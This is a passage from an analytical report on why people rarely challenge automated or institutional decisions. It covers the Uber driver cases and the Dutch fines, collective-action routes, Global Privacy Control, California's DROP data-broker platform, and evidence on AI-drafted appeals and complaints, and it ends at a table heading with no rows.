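Poorer people may invoke protections less often because they have less to gain. Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2020), in *My Taxes are Too Darn High*, studied homeowners in Dallas County, Texas, who can protest their property tax for free. In 2020, owners protested for 42.0 percent of homes worth more than $500,000 and 8.9 percent of those worth less than $100,000. Owners of expensive homes stand to save more, and the researchers estimated that an extra $100 in expected savings raised the probability of a protest by 2.14 percentage points.

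Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Protests saved an average of $485, or 8.2 percent of the average tax bill. At that percentage and the county's average tax rate, the owner of a $100,000 home would save about $165 and the owner of a $500,000 home about $825. The $660 difference would account for about 14 points of the 33-point gap. However, this calculation applies an estimate for small changes to a large one, and many homes in the top group are worth far more than $500,000. The amount at stake clearly matters, but it probably does not explain the whole gap.

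Poorer people could also have weaker cases. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* (Hoagland, Yu and Horný, 2024) reports that American insurers denied preventive care claims at a rate of 2.11 percent for households with incomes under $30,000 and 1.02 percent for those with $100,000 or more. But billing errors, which a clinic can often correct, were also more common for patients with lower incomes. Health Exec's *Patients making under $50K are less likely to have claim denials reversed* reports that contested denials were reversed in 48 percent of cases for households under $50,000 and 52 percent for those over $100,000. The difference is small, but it is hard to interpret because the figures include only denials that people chose to contest.

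The welfare scandals are stronger evidence against this explanation. Debts calculated by averaging alone had no legal basis in Australia, and most of Michigan's automated fraud findings were wrong, so weak cases can't explain most of the failures to challenge decisions in either place.

Trust may matter as well as money and knowledge. The racial gap in complaints did not shrink for frauds that cost victims thousands of dollars. Raval reasoned that it should have if ignorance kept people from complaining, because victims would notice such losses and look for help. The gap for Hispanic areas was smaller where more residents were immigrants or spoke other languages, which counts against a simple language barrier. *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals* (Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon, 2024) reports survey experiments with Indiana homeowners in which both a lack of information and perceived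 discrimination contributed to the racial gap in appeals.

### Trials of simpler forms and free help

If people stay silent because of the work involved, reducing that work should lead more of them to act. In *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) tested this with 35,050 Americans who had not claimed a tax credit for low-income workers despite an earlier notice. In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) studied about 30,000 people aged 60 and over in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but did not receive it. They sent letters to about two thirds of them, chosen at random, and offered half of the recipients phone help with the application.

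In Dallas County, Nathan and colleagues sent randomly chosen homeowners a step-by-step guide to protesting their property taxes, and gave some of them an argument to copy into the form. Six years later in the same county, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues added an AI chatbot to a website that already offered instructions and evidence (*Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, 2026). The table shows the share of people who claimed, enrolled or filed.

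| Trial | Comparison group | Group with more help |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | 14% with a repeat of the complex notice | 23% with a simpler notice |
| Food assistance | 6% with no letter | 11% with a letter, 18% with a letter and phone help |
| Dallas letter | 8.7% with no letter | About 13.7% with a guide and a ready-made argument |
| Dallas chatbot | 41.4% with the website alone | 50.5% with the website and the chatbot |

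The first two trials show that missing information and the effort of claiming a benefit held back many people on low incomes. Phone help tripled enrolment in food assistance, although 82 percent of the people offered the help still did not enrol. Some may not have read the letter, and others may not have wanted the benefit. The trials concerned benefits rather than objections to decisions, so they did not test whether fear of challenging an authority holds people back.

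Help may not reach the people who need it most. The pensioners who enrolled because of the food assistance trial were less needy than those who usually enrol. The chatbot had a smaller effect on homeowners who were less educated, owned cheaper homes or belonged to a minority, so it may have widened the gap. *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* covers only 645 households that visited the website after the researchers mailed 45,200 invitations, and its estimates of the differences between groups are imprecise. Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2025) suggest that aiming low-cost help at disadvantaged groups could avoid this problem.

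Help may also come too late to make much difference. In *Randomized Evidence in Legal Assistance* (2012), Greiner and Pattanayak randomly offered free representation by Harvard law students to people with unemployment benefit appeals. The offer had no clear effect on whether they won, and it delayed their cases. These people had already sought legal help, and many in the comparison group found a representative elsewhere, so the result is weak evidence about people who never appeal.

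In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied the closure of local US government offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. After the closures, the number of recipients in the surrounding areas fell by 16 percent, with the largest falls among people with little education and people with moderately severe conditions. The closures did not change the benefits or the eligibility rules, so the larger fall among less educated people cannot easily be explained by their having less to gain or weaker claims.

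## When groups act for individuals

Case managers and legal aid lawyers mostly help one person at a time. An association, a union or a class action lawyer can take up the same grievance for thousands of people and do most of the asking, proving and persisting for them. How much each person still has to do depends on the legal route.

### Who signs up and who pays

Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit body that works on data protection to complain to a regulator or go to court on their behalf. They have to find the body and sign a mandate, but the complaint is free, and the body is funded by donations, fees or grants. Member states may also let such bodies act without a mandate, except to claim compensation. *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond*, from the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, found that workplace data rights are widely underenforced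 and called for every country to implement Article 80 in full.

Since June 2023, the EU's Representative Actions Directive has let approved bodies, mostly consumer organisations, sue over breaches of many EU laws, including the GDPR. These bodies can seek an injunction without consumers signing up. When they seek compensation, each country decides whether consumers are included automatically or must opt in, but people who live in another country must always opt in. The losing side normally pays the costs. The directive protects only consumers, so it doesn't cover a driver's dispute with a platform about her work.

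In an American class action for money, everyone who fits the definition of the class belongs to it unless they opt out. The lawyers advance the costs and take a share of what they win. In age discrimination claims over jobs, however, each person has to opt in. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley pursue such a claim on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. By Workday's count, employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. To join, an older applicant has to know that an employer who turned her down used Workday.

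A union can also pay for a lawsuit by a few of its members. The other members don't have to do anything, but the judgment directly helps only the claimants unless the company changes its practice for everyone.

| Route | Who still has to act | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint through an association (GDPR) | Each complainant signs a mandate | The association |
| EU representative action | Nobody, for an injunction; for money, it depends on the country | The consumer body or a funder, and in the end usually the loser |
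| US class action | Nobody, to belong; often everyone, to get paid | The lawyers, out of what they win |
| Union-backed claim | A few named claimants | Union members and donors |

### The drivers who sued in Amsterdam

Uber drivers have tried several of these routes. British drivers, supported by the App Drivers and Couriers Union and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps platform workers get their data, started with access requests. In July 2020, after years of unsatisfactory answers, they brought a crowdfunded court case against Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters. The union told Fortune (2020) that it had helped hundreds of drivers make requests, but that Uber "refuses to accept any collective approach". Uber said its privacy team worked hard to provide the data individuals were entitled to.

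The first judgments, in March 2021, were mixed. One ordered Ola, a competitor of Uber, to explain the logic of an automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation. But the drivers who said software had deactivated their Uber accounts lost on that point, because the judges accepted that employees had been involved. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that in another case a month later, Uber did not appear, and the court ordered it to reinstate the drivers within a week and pay €3,536.89 in costs.

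The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three appeals on 4 April 2023. In the deactivation case, Uber had closed four drivers' accounts, accusing them of fraud, and told them the decision was final. It argued that software had only flagged the drivers and that two members of its risk team had made the decision. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that three drivers won because Uber could not show what its employees had contributed and had never asked them for their side. The fourth lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account.

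The other two appeals were about access to data. TaxiPoint reports that six drivers brought the appeal against Uber and three brought the appeal against Ola. The Uber drivers wanted to know how the company matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated ratings. Uber had sent some of them PDF files, which the court did not accept as a machine-readable format. The court also rejected Uber's argument about trade secrets. It gave Uber a month to comply or face a penalty, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

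Uber still did not fully comply. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, in a case about two drivers from Portugal and the United Kingdom (Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023)). The sum was large for two drivers because of Uber's delay. If Uber had handed over the information on time, it would have paid no penalty, however much work the drivers had lost.

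### The French complaint and the fine

The complaint that led to the fine started with Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber near Lille from 2015 to 2019. He sometimes worked 60 to 70 hours a week for less than €6 an hour, and could not understand why others earned more. Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* reports that Uber refused or only partly met his requests for his data. After he organised protests with his union in 2019, Uber disconnected him without explanation. He went to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, and later met the founder of PersonalData.IO, a Geneva association that helps platform workers use their data rights.

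171 French drivers complained about Uber through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the complaint to 2020, with additions in 2021, while PersonalData.IO's press release *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026) dates it to 2019. The CNIL forwarded the complaint to the Dutch authority, which is the lead regulator for Uber because of the company's Amsterdam headquarters. The Dutch investigation began in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*.

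This complaint has led to three fines. The authority fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data to the United States. The largest fine, €824,990,000, followed in August 2026. The authority found that between 2018 and 2022, software alone had temporarily deactivated drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, and had permanently deactivated some with persistently low ratings. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

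Uber rejects the finding. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling) reports Uber's claims that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, saying that few drivers were affected and that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That count covers only one year and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud. The authority has not published its own count, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026). It based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion and set it at a little under half the legal maximum.

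Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling as of 8 October 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports that Uber is also appealing the €290 million fine.

The complainants waited about six years for the decision on deactivations, and four of those years came after the conduct had ended. They get nothing from the fines, which go to the Dutch state. PersonalData.IO is preparing a separate class action to win compensation for drivers.

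Other drivers may have gained more. Around 120,000 people drove for Uber in Europe at the time of the earlier violations, according to the Dutch authority's announcement of the first fine (*Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*), so roughly one in 700 complained. The authority says that Uber has stopped the violations, which also protects drivers who did not complain. It is less clear whether the complaint caused Uber to stop. Uber said that the authority had examined policies the company had discontinued years ago (Vimal, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals*). Uber may have dropped them because of the investigation, the lawsuits in Amsterdam or its own business reasons.

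### A claim for 241,000 drivers

Worker Info Exchange has since taken Uber to court over pay. In November 2025, it wrote to Uber demanding that the company stop using AI to set drivers' pay, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025). It then filed a collective action in Amsterdam, which relates to about 241,000 drivers in the EU and the UK, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. Worker Info Exchange claims that Uber's software unlawfully sets a personal price for each trip and has pushed earnings down. Uber categorically denies this and says that it does not adjust offers based on a driver's past behaviour.

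Dutch law lets a non-profit sue for a whole group. Residents of the Netherlands are included unless they opt out, but people abroad normally have to opt in. Most of these drivers live abroad and can join through an online form. Under WIE International's *Participation Agreement*, drivers pay nothing upfront and nothing if the claim fails, because a litigation funder, Innsworth Capital, covers the costs. If the claim succeeds, Innsworth gets its costs back and up to 25 percent of each driver's compensation, or 22.5 percent for union members, unless WIE International can make Uber pay these amounts.

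In return, the driver gives up most control over the case. The organisation decides on strategy and settlements, and she may not join another case about the same claims. If she leaves after the case is filed and later receives money from it, she still owes the funder its share. These terms seem acceptable for someone who would never sue alone, but to learn them she has to read a contract governed by Dutch law.

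The claim also covers the transfers of drivers' data to the United States from August 2021 to November 2023 that led to the €290 million fine. If that fine survives the appeal, the regulator's findings should make it easier for drivers to win compensation.

### Limiting what people may use access requests for

All of these cases depended on data that only the companies held. American litigants can usually demand documents from the other side through a procedure called *discovery*. Many European countries have nothing comparable, and workers have used access requests instead. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung gives the example of an Italian platform worker who used data obtained this way in court. That was the first Italian case in which a judge recognised a platform worker as an employee.

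Under current law, people don't have to say why they want their data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for a German patient who wanted his dental records to prepare a malpractice claim. The dentist had to provide the first copy free, whatever the patient's purpose.

The Commission's Digital Omnibus would let an organisation refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person is abusing the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". It would have to show only reasonable grounds for believing that a request is excessive. If a driver wanted to challenge her deactivation in an employment court and asked Uber for the reasons behind it, Uber could object that her real purpose was the employment case rather than protecting her data.

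In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec examined how the proposed amendments would have affected four workplace cases that had ended in regulatory action or a successful claim, including those against Uber and Ola. Turki (2026) summarises the results in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. In the cases about access to data, the companies could have argued that the drivers were gathering evidence for a labour dispute. The drivers might then have had to write narrower requests, fight refusals or hire a lawyer to get data that the companies already held.

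In the deactivation case, the researchers conclude that the Omnibus's looser contract exception for automated decisions would have put Uber in a stronger position.

The study is a legal thought experiment from a trade union body, and judges might read the new wording more narrowly. The six Uber drivers wanted to understand how software was treating them, which is close to the core purpose of the access right. They might well have won anyway, but only after Uber refused their request and they sued. The argument about deactivation seems weaker. Even when an automated decision is necessary for a contract, the company must let the person contest it, and Uber had told these drivers that its decision was final.

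Companies have a legitimate complaint about data requests. To answer one broad request, an employer may have to search years of emails and black out other people's names. Employers say that dismissed staff file such requests mainly to push up a severance payment. In a German case, a man signed up for the newsletter of an optician, Brillen Rottler, and asked for his data 13 days later. The firm refused because it believed that he routinely did this to provoke violations and collect compensation. He demanded €1,000. An Advocate General advised the Court of Justice in 2025 that even a first request can be abusive if the company proves abusive intent.

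The EU's data protection authorities suggest a similar test for the Omnibus. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, reports that they welcome a clearer definition of abuse but want it to depend on abusive intention, not on whether the person has a purpose beyond data protection. This would let the optician refuse if its suspicion is right, without letting Uber refuse drivers who have a genuine dispute. The Commission's wording is riskier, especially for groups, because a hundred identical requests from union members might look like a campaign against the company.

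The law professor Veena Dubal doubts that workers should have to depend on such requests. In *Data Laws at Work* (2025), she argues that the law should ban harmful practices at work, not just reveal them.

### Claim rates

When a group wins money, its members often still have to file a claim to collect it. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) examined settlements that required a claim. In the median settlement, 9 percent of eligible people filed one. The average was 4 percent when larger settlements were given more weight, so the typical eligible person was less likely to claim than the median suggests. People claimed less often when notified by email than by post.

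Some later settlements have drawn a larger share of eligible claims. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over identifying people in Illinois from photographs without their consent. About 22 percent of those eligible filed claims, and each claimant received nearly $400. In the Anthropic book settlement, copyright owners expected about $3,000 a book and claimed more than 90 percent of the eligible books. These cases suggest that people are more likely to claim larger sums, although both settlements also received unusual publicity, and many of the copyright owners were publishers.

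Settlements can avoid the problem when the company knows who its customers are and can pay them directly. Uber, for instance, has drivers' bank details and a record of every trip. If Worker Info Exchange wins, a court or settlement could in principle require Uber to calculate each driver's loss, so drivers would not need old payslips to prove it.

### Arbitration and funding

Many Americans can't join a class action because they have agreed not to. In their terms of service and employment contracts, companies include *arbitration clauses*, which send disputes to a private arbitrator and usually forbid group claims. The Supreme Court upheld such bans for consumers in 2011 and for employees in 2018. Someone who loses $50 under such a clause has to bring a claim alone, and very few do.

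The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Arbitration Study* (2015) counted about 600 individual arbitrations a year, some of them started by companies, in six consumer finance markets. Class settlements in consumer finance covered about 32 million people a year. In 2017 the bureau banned clauses that block class actions, but Congress overturned the ban within months.

Lawyers have found a partial way around mandatory arbitration clauses by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once. Uber told investors in 2019 that more than 60,000 drivers had filed or threatened arbitration over their employment status, and that settling with most of them would cost at least $146 million. But each driver still has to sign up, and lawyers take on such campaigns only when they expect a large total payout. EU consumer law generally bars companies from forcing consumers into arbitration.

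Funders choose their cases by size too. If an error in a city's benefits software cost 200 people €500 each, their combined loss would be €100,000. A contested lawsuit might cost more than that, so no investor would back them. When a funder does pay, its interests can still differ from the group's. Innsworth, which is funding the Uber pay claim, also funded a British case against Mastercard on behalf of about 44 million consumers. When their representative, Walter Merricks, agreed to settle for £200 million in December 2024, Innsworth opposed the deal as far too low. A funder may want to fight on for a bigger return, while many claimants would rather have a smaller payment soon.

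### People without an organisation

Group members can also disagree with each other. The Dutch union FNV asked the courts to treat Uber's drivers as employees, but some drivers sided with Uber because they saw themselves as entrepreneurs. Eurofound's *Uber ruling Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers* (2026) reports that FNV won at first, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in January 2026 that the drivers could not be classified as employees as a group.

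Drivers are still easier to organise than most people judged by software. They work for one company, talk to each other at airports and stations, and soon hear when others lose their accounts. Ben Ali was poorly paid, but he had a union, and through an acquaintance he found a mathematician willing to help. Two people refused by a bank because of the same faulty score will probably never meet, and neither has reason to think there are others. The same is true of job applicants filtered out by a program. Migrants without papers may know who shares their problem but be afraid to sign a mandate.

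An organisation can protect people it hasn't identified only if the law lets it sue without their signatures. The consumer organisation that went to court in Cologne to stop Meta's AI training had that power, but it lost.

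## One request for many companies, and software that files claims

People with no organisation behind them might still use their rights if doing so took very little work. Some tools send one request to many companies, and others write the request or the appeal. But the person has to know that the tool exists and decide to use it.

### A signal from the browser

California's privacy law lets people tell a business to stop selling their personal data or sharing it for targeted advertising. Without a tool, they have to find the right link on every website they visit. *Global Privacy Control* (GPC) is a browser setting that replaces those links by sending a short message with each page request, asking the site not to sell or share the visitor's data. *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025), from the web standards body W3C, defines the message. Sebastian Zimmeck, a computer scientist, told California's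 privacy agency that GPC is like a little robot pressing the opt-out button on every site (Zimmeck (2026), in *Background and Development of Global Privacy Control*).

Businesses above the size thresholds in California's law must obey the signal if they sell or share data. Under CalPrivacy's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), the business must treat the signal as a valid request for that browser and any profile linked to it, and for the person herself if it knows who she is. It can't ask for more information first. The signal overrides any earlier agreement to let the business sell her data, though the business may point out the conflict.

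A person who browses without logging in therefore has to turn the signal on separately on her phone and her laptop. The signal also doesn't stop a company from using her data for its own purposes, such as training an AI model, so she still has to find each service's training setting.

W3C TAG's *WG New Spec* (2026) names five states where businesses must honour GPC. Cookiebot's *The New Browser Setting That Could Quietly Dismantle Your Marketing Data* (2026), from a company that sells consent software, counts twelve. In the European Union, the Digital Omnibus has prompted interest in automated signals. PPC Land's *GPC could cut EU consent banners but law must catch up first* describes a study of whether GPC could work there.

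Few people seem to send the signal. DataGrail, another vendor of privacy software, says 1.3 percent of users send GPC or an older signal, Do Not Track. Amazon reported about 349.5 million advertising opt-out requests in 2025, most of them from visits with GPC already on, but that total may represent far fewer people. If each visit counted as a request, about a million people visiting every day would be enough to produce it.

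Use of Global Privacy Control (GPC) may rise soon. Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo have it built in, but Chrome and Edge users have needed an extension. From 1 January 2027, California's Opt Me Out Act requires every browser to offer such a signal. It does not require browsers to turn the signal on. If they leave it off, an on-screen prompt like Apple's about tracking would probably raise use far more than a switch three menus deep in Chrome.

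### Whether websites obey

Early compliance was low. For *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023), researchers crawled the 25,000 most popular websites and found 235 that honoured GPC in November 2022. That rose to 715 by January 2023, just after amendments to California's law took effect, and to 814 by that November, or about 27 percent of the 2,987 sites that then offered some way to opt out. *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (2024) reports a similar share in a different sample, 239 of 911 sites.

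Many websites have no duty to respond because they don't sell data or are too small for the law to apply. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* therefore concentrates on sites that showed evidence of selling or sharing data. About a third of these sites recorded visitors' opt-out status in a form the researchers could read, and the method can't check the rest. Of the sites it could check, 44 percent fully registered the opt-out in December 2023.

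Recent audits are no more encouraging, but they come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. PPC Land's *Explaining GPC* reports that 55 percent of the 7,634 popular sites webXray tested from a Californian address in March 2026 set advertising cookies despite the signal. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* notes that webXray markets its tool to litigators looking for violations. A cookie also doesn't prove that a website sold data because, as *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) explains, the website may still pass data to a "service provider", a contractor barred from using the data for its own purposes.

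Authorities have fined several companies for ignoring the signal, starting with the cosmetics retailer Sephora in 2022. Investigators found 118 advertising cookies on the health site Healthline after they had opted out by banner, link and GPC. In November 2026 the agency settled with Polaris for $910,986. *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) describes how a button labelled "Decline All" triggered a Meta tracking pixel, code that reports visits to Meta. An ordinary visitor would have assumed the button had worked. GPC saves people from having to opt out of each site separately, but they still have no practical way to check whether a company has complied.

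### One deletion request for every data broker

GPC works only with sites that a person visits. *Data brokers* collect and sell information about people who have never dealt with them and mostly haven't heard of them. Some of that information ends up in AI training. Brokers in California must disclose whether they shared data with generative AI developers or sold it to them in the past year, according to CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026).

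Californians could already ask each broker separately to delete their data, but at ten minutes each, requests to 600 brokers would have taken 100 hours. The Markup's *It’s easier for Californians to escape data brokers following a Markup investigation* (2026) describes website code that made it harder for people to use this right. Much of that code disappeared after journalists exposed it.

On 1 January 2026 California opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which sends one request to every registered data broker. A request takes less than ten minutes, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). The user proves that she lives in California and then enters her name, email address and phone number and, if she likes, identifiers for her phone, television or car.

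The platform turns these details into codes by *hashing*, a calculation that always produces the same code from the same input but is very hard to reverse. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to download the codes at least once every 45 days, hash their own records in the same way, and look for matches. They must delete matching data unless it is exempt, and report the result. A broker that fails to do so risks a fine of $200 per request per day (CalPrivacy's *DROP for data brokers*). With 600,000 requests on the platform, a broker that ignored them all would in theory owe $120 million a day.

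Hashing protects users' privacy but makes matching less reliable. If a broker knows a woman only by an email address she gave up years ago, and she doesn't enter that address, the hashes will not match. The broker can then truthfully report that it found no record of her while continuing to sell her data.

The platform has legal limits too. Brokers may keep information from public records, and the platform doesn't cover credit reports, which come under federal law, or data that a person gave a company directly. The woman whose credit file contains her namesake's default can't use DROP to remove it and has to dispute the entry with the credit bureau.

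### How many Californians have used it

More than 600,000 people had used DROP by 24 November 2026 (Smalley 2026, *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*). California has about 35 million internet users (PPC Land, *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks*), so about 1.7 percent of them had used it after eleven months. By comparison, 5.6 percent of patients in England have opted out of sharing their health records, though they have had eight years to do so and two national controversies have drawn attention to the choice.

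The requests came in bursts. CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) reports that the platform had more than 242,000 by 27 February and 300,000 by early June. *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Update* (Rosemblat and Andrusov, 2026) gives 345,000 for 15 July. About 105,000 more came in the next 23 days, around the time brokers had to start deleting data. Opt-outs from sharing health records in England also jumped around a deadline in 2021.

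Only 20 percent of consumers in an agency survey had heard of CalPrivacy, White reports in *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike*. The request counts don't include users' income or education, so they can't show whether DROP reaches poorer Californians better than the old procedure did. Having to prove residency may deter some people; 19 percent of comments in user feedback were about verification.

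For those who sign up, one request seems to achieve a lot. By early October, 70 percent of users had gotten at least 100 brokers to delete data, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). The average passed 200 deletions per user in November. But *The Fine Print*, which Tobin (2026) wrote for a company with its own privacy app, points out that brokers report these deletions themselves. Independent audits don't start until 2028. Reporters at The Markup have recruited readers for an earlier test, which they announced in *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026).

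There are reasons to check whether brokers comply. Only 30 percent of registered brokers began processing requests in the first week of August, though the 45-day cycle allowed them longer. According to Consumer Reports' *Companies Make It Hard to Access Your Personal Data*, a third of data brokers failed to fulfil requests under state privacy laws. Brokers that never register don't download the list. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* describes a Virginia company that registered late, paid $36,400 and promised to honour DROP requests.

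The brokers pay for much of the system through a yearly fee, which will rise from $6,000 to $9,500 in 2027. One privacy professional told the agency's board that this would strain registered companies and suggested using money from fines on unregistered companies instead.

### Agents who ask for someone else

DROP covers only brokers. For other companies, a Californian can appoint an *authorised agent*, a person or business that makes privacy requests for her. Consumer Reports offers this service through an app called Permission Slip. The agent finds the forms and sends the requests, but she may still have some work to do, because a company may ask for proof of her permission and, for some requests, may also ask her to confirm her identity.

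Companies have good reason to be careful when someone asks for a copy of personal data. In *GDPArrrrr* (2019), James Pavur and Casey Knerr describe how Pavur requested his fiancée's data under European law, in her name and with her consent. About a quarter of the organisations that held her data handed it over without properly checking who was asking. The danger is much smaller when an agent only asks a company to stop selling data, since a false request reveals nothing. CalPrivacy fined Honda $632,500 in 2025, partly because it made people confirm directly that they had authorised an agent, even for opt-outs.

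Anderson and McCulloh (2026) summarise more than 40 comments to the agency in *Reducing Friction in the Exercise of Privacy Rights*. Consumers and agents complained of obstacles, and businesses disagreed with agents about verification. These complaints can't show how often agents succeed. Anderson and McCulloh recommend banning repeated CAPTCHAs, duplicate forms and, in most cases, blocks or limits on requests from one address. Such blocks and limits are especially hard on agents, who send requests for many people. Anderson and McCulloh also want the agency to offer a tool that writes one message invoking every applicable right, which the person can paste into an email.

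An AI assistant could do much of an agent's work, but it can fail to convey a choice its user has already made. Rijo (2026) reports in *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing* that two common protocols for connecting AI agents to other software, MCP and A2A, have no field for privacy preferences. A woman who has turned on GPC in her browser may therefore shop through an assistant that never passes on her refusal.

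### Appeals and complaints written by AI

Patients can also use AI to appeal an insurer's denial. They upload the denial letter and some medical details, and the software drafts an appeal that cites the policy and relevant research. Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health are free for patients, while Claimable charges a fee.

Success rates for such tools come mostly from the companies behind them, and even an accurate rate needs a baseline. Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly overturn about 80 percent of appealed denials, so a tool that won 80 percent of similar appeals might write no better a letter than a patient's relative would. Its main benefit would then be the appeals that nobody would otherwise have filed. To measure that benefit, a researcher would have to offer the tool to a random selection of patients with denials, then compare their appeals and reversals with those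 of patients who weren't offered it.

The best evidence on complaints comes from the public database of the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator. *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2023) analysed more than a million complaints about financial companies and found that those that appeared to be AI-written were more likely to bring the customer relief. People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so the paper also reports experiments, which suggest that AI makes complaints clearer and more persuasive.

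People with less education also seem to use AI to write complaints. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had helped to write about 18 percent of complaint text in the same database by late 2024. The share was 19.9 percent in areas with fewer graduates and 17.4 percent elsewhere. These estimates are based on word patterns and describe areas rather than individuals. They also cover only people who complained, so they can't show whether AI led anyone to complain who otherwise wouldn't have.

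The Dallas County chatbot trial did test that. The chatbot led to more protests, but less educated owners benefited less. Both results can be true, because AI may help weak writers most once they have decided to complain, but people who haven't decided still need the confidence or time to begin.

Bad advice is a further risk, and people with no lawyer to correct it are the most exposed. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called a robot lawyer, had never tested whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the commission finalized its order against the company in 2025. In *Deysel v Electra Lift Co* (2025), an Australian worker used ChatGPT to prepare a claim over the end of his job, and filed it more than two years after the 21-day deadline. The Fair Work Commission, which decides such disputes,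 dismissed the claim as one that should never have been made.

### What happens at the other end

Every hopeless claim takes up a reviewer's time. The Fair Work Commission's president, Adam Hatcher, has named AI tools as one cause of its fast-growing caseload. Their share of the growth is hard to establish, because the number of dismissals also changes with the economy and reviewers can't reliably tell which applications a chatbot wrote. A fluent letter with an invented precedent can take longer to answer than a clumsy handwritten one, because someone has to look up the precedent.

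Companies may put less effort into their replies when complaints become easy to file. The large American credit bureaus did this before chatbots were common, when credit repair firms were sending disputes in bulk. A CFPB report of January 2022 found that the three largest bureaus relied heavily on template responses and often gave no substantive answer if they suspected that a third party was involved. They reported relief in under 2 percent of the complaints the CFPB examined for 2021, down from nearly 25 percent in 2019. Some of the bulk disputes were surely baseless, but a person with a real error in their file who had only got help with the letter would have received the same template.

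Software can now write the rejections too, and her AI tool can answer them, so persisting, which used to be one of the hardest steps, may take her almost no effort. The exchange still won't help her until it reaches someone who will look at the file and can change the decision.

Suppose a complaint body can properly review 800 cases a year, and a bank has wrongly refused 1,000 well-placed people and 1,000 hard-pressed people. Without AI, 600 of the first group and 200 of the second complain, and the body reviews every case. With AI, 900 of the first group and 600 of the second complain, so the body picks 800 of the 1,500 cases at random. In the last row, another 1,000 people without a valid case also complain because AI makes it easy.

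| | Well-placed people who get a review | Hard-pressed people who get a review | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 600 | 200 | 3.0 |
| With AI | 480 | 320 | 1.5 |
| With AI and 1,000 baseless complaints | 288 | 192 | 1.5 |

Easier filing halves the ratio between the groups in both cases. In the last row, however, the gap narrows because the well-placed lose more than the hard-pressed, who are also slightly worse off than they were without AI. The number of wrongly refused people who get a review falls from 800 to 480.

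The outcome would be better if the body hired more reviewers or could quickly identify baseless complaints. It would be worse if the body gave priority to people who pursued their complaints hardest, since those who were better placed to do so would again move ahead. Complaint bodies may be tempted to charge a fee or demand more documents. Either would reduce the number of complaints, but a fee would first deter people short of money, and a demand for documents would be a problem for someone who had lost a payslip, even with AI to help fill in the form.

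## Duties that apply without a request

Even when complaints are easier to file, someone must have time to read them. A legislature can instead require companies and public bodies to act before anyone complains, and the table shows five ways to do so.

| Duty | Who acts | What triggers it | Who notices if it isn't done |
|---|---|---|---|
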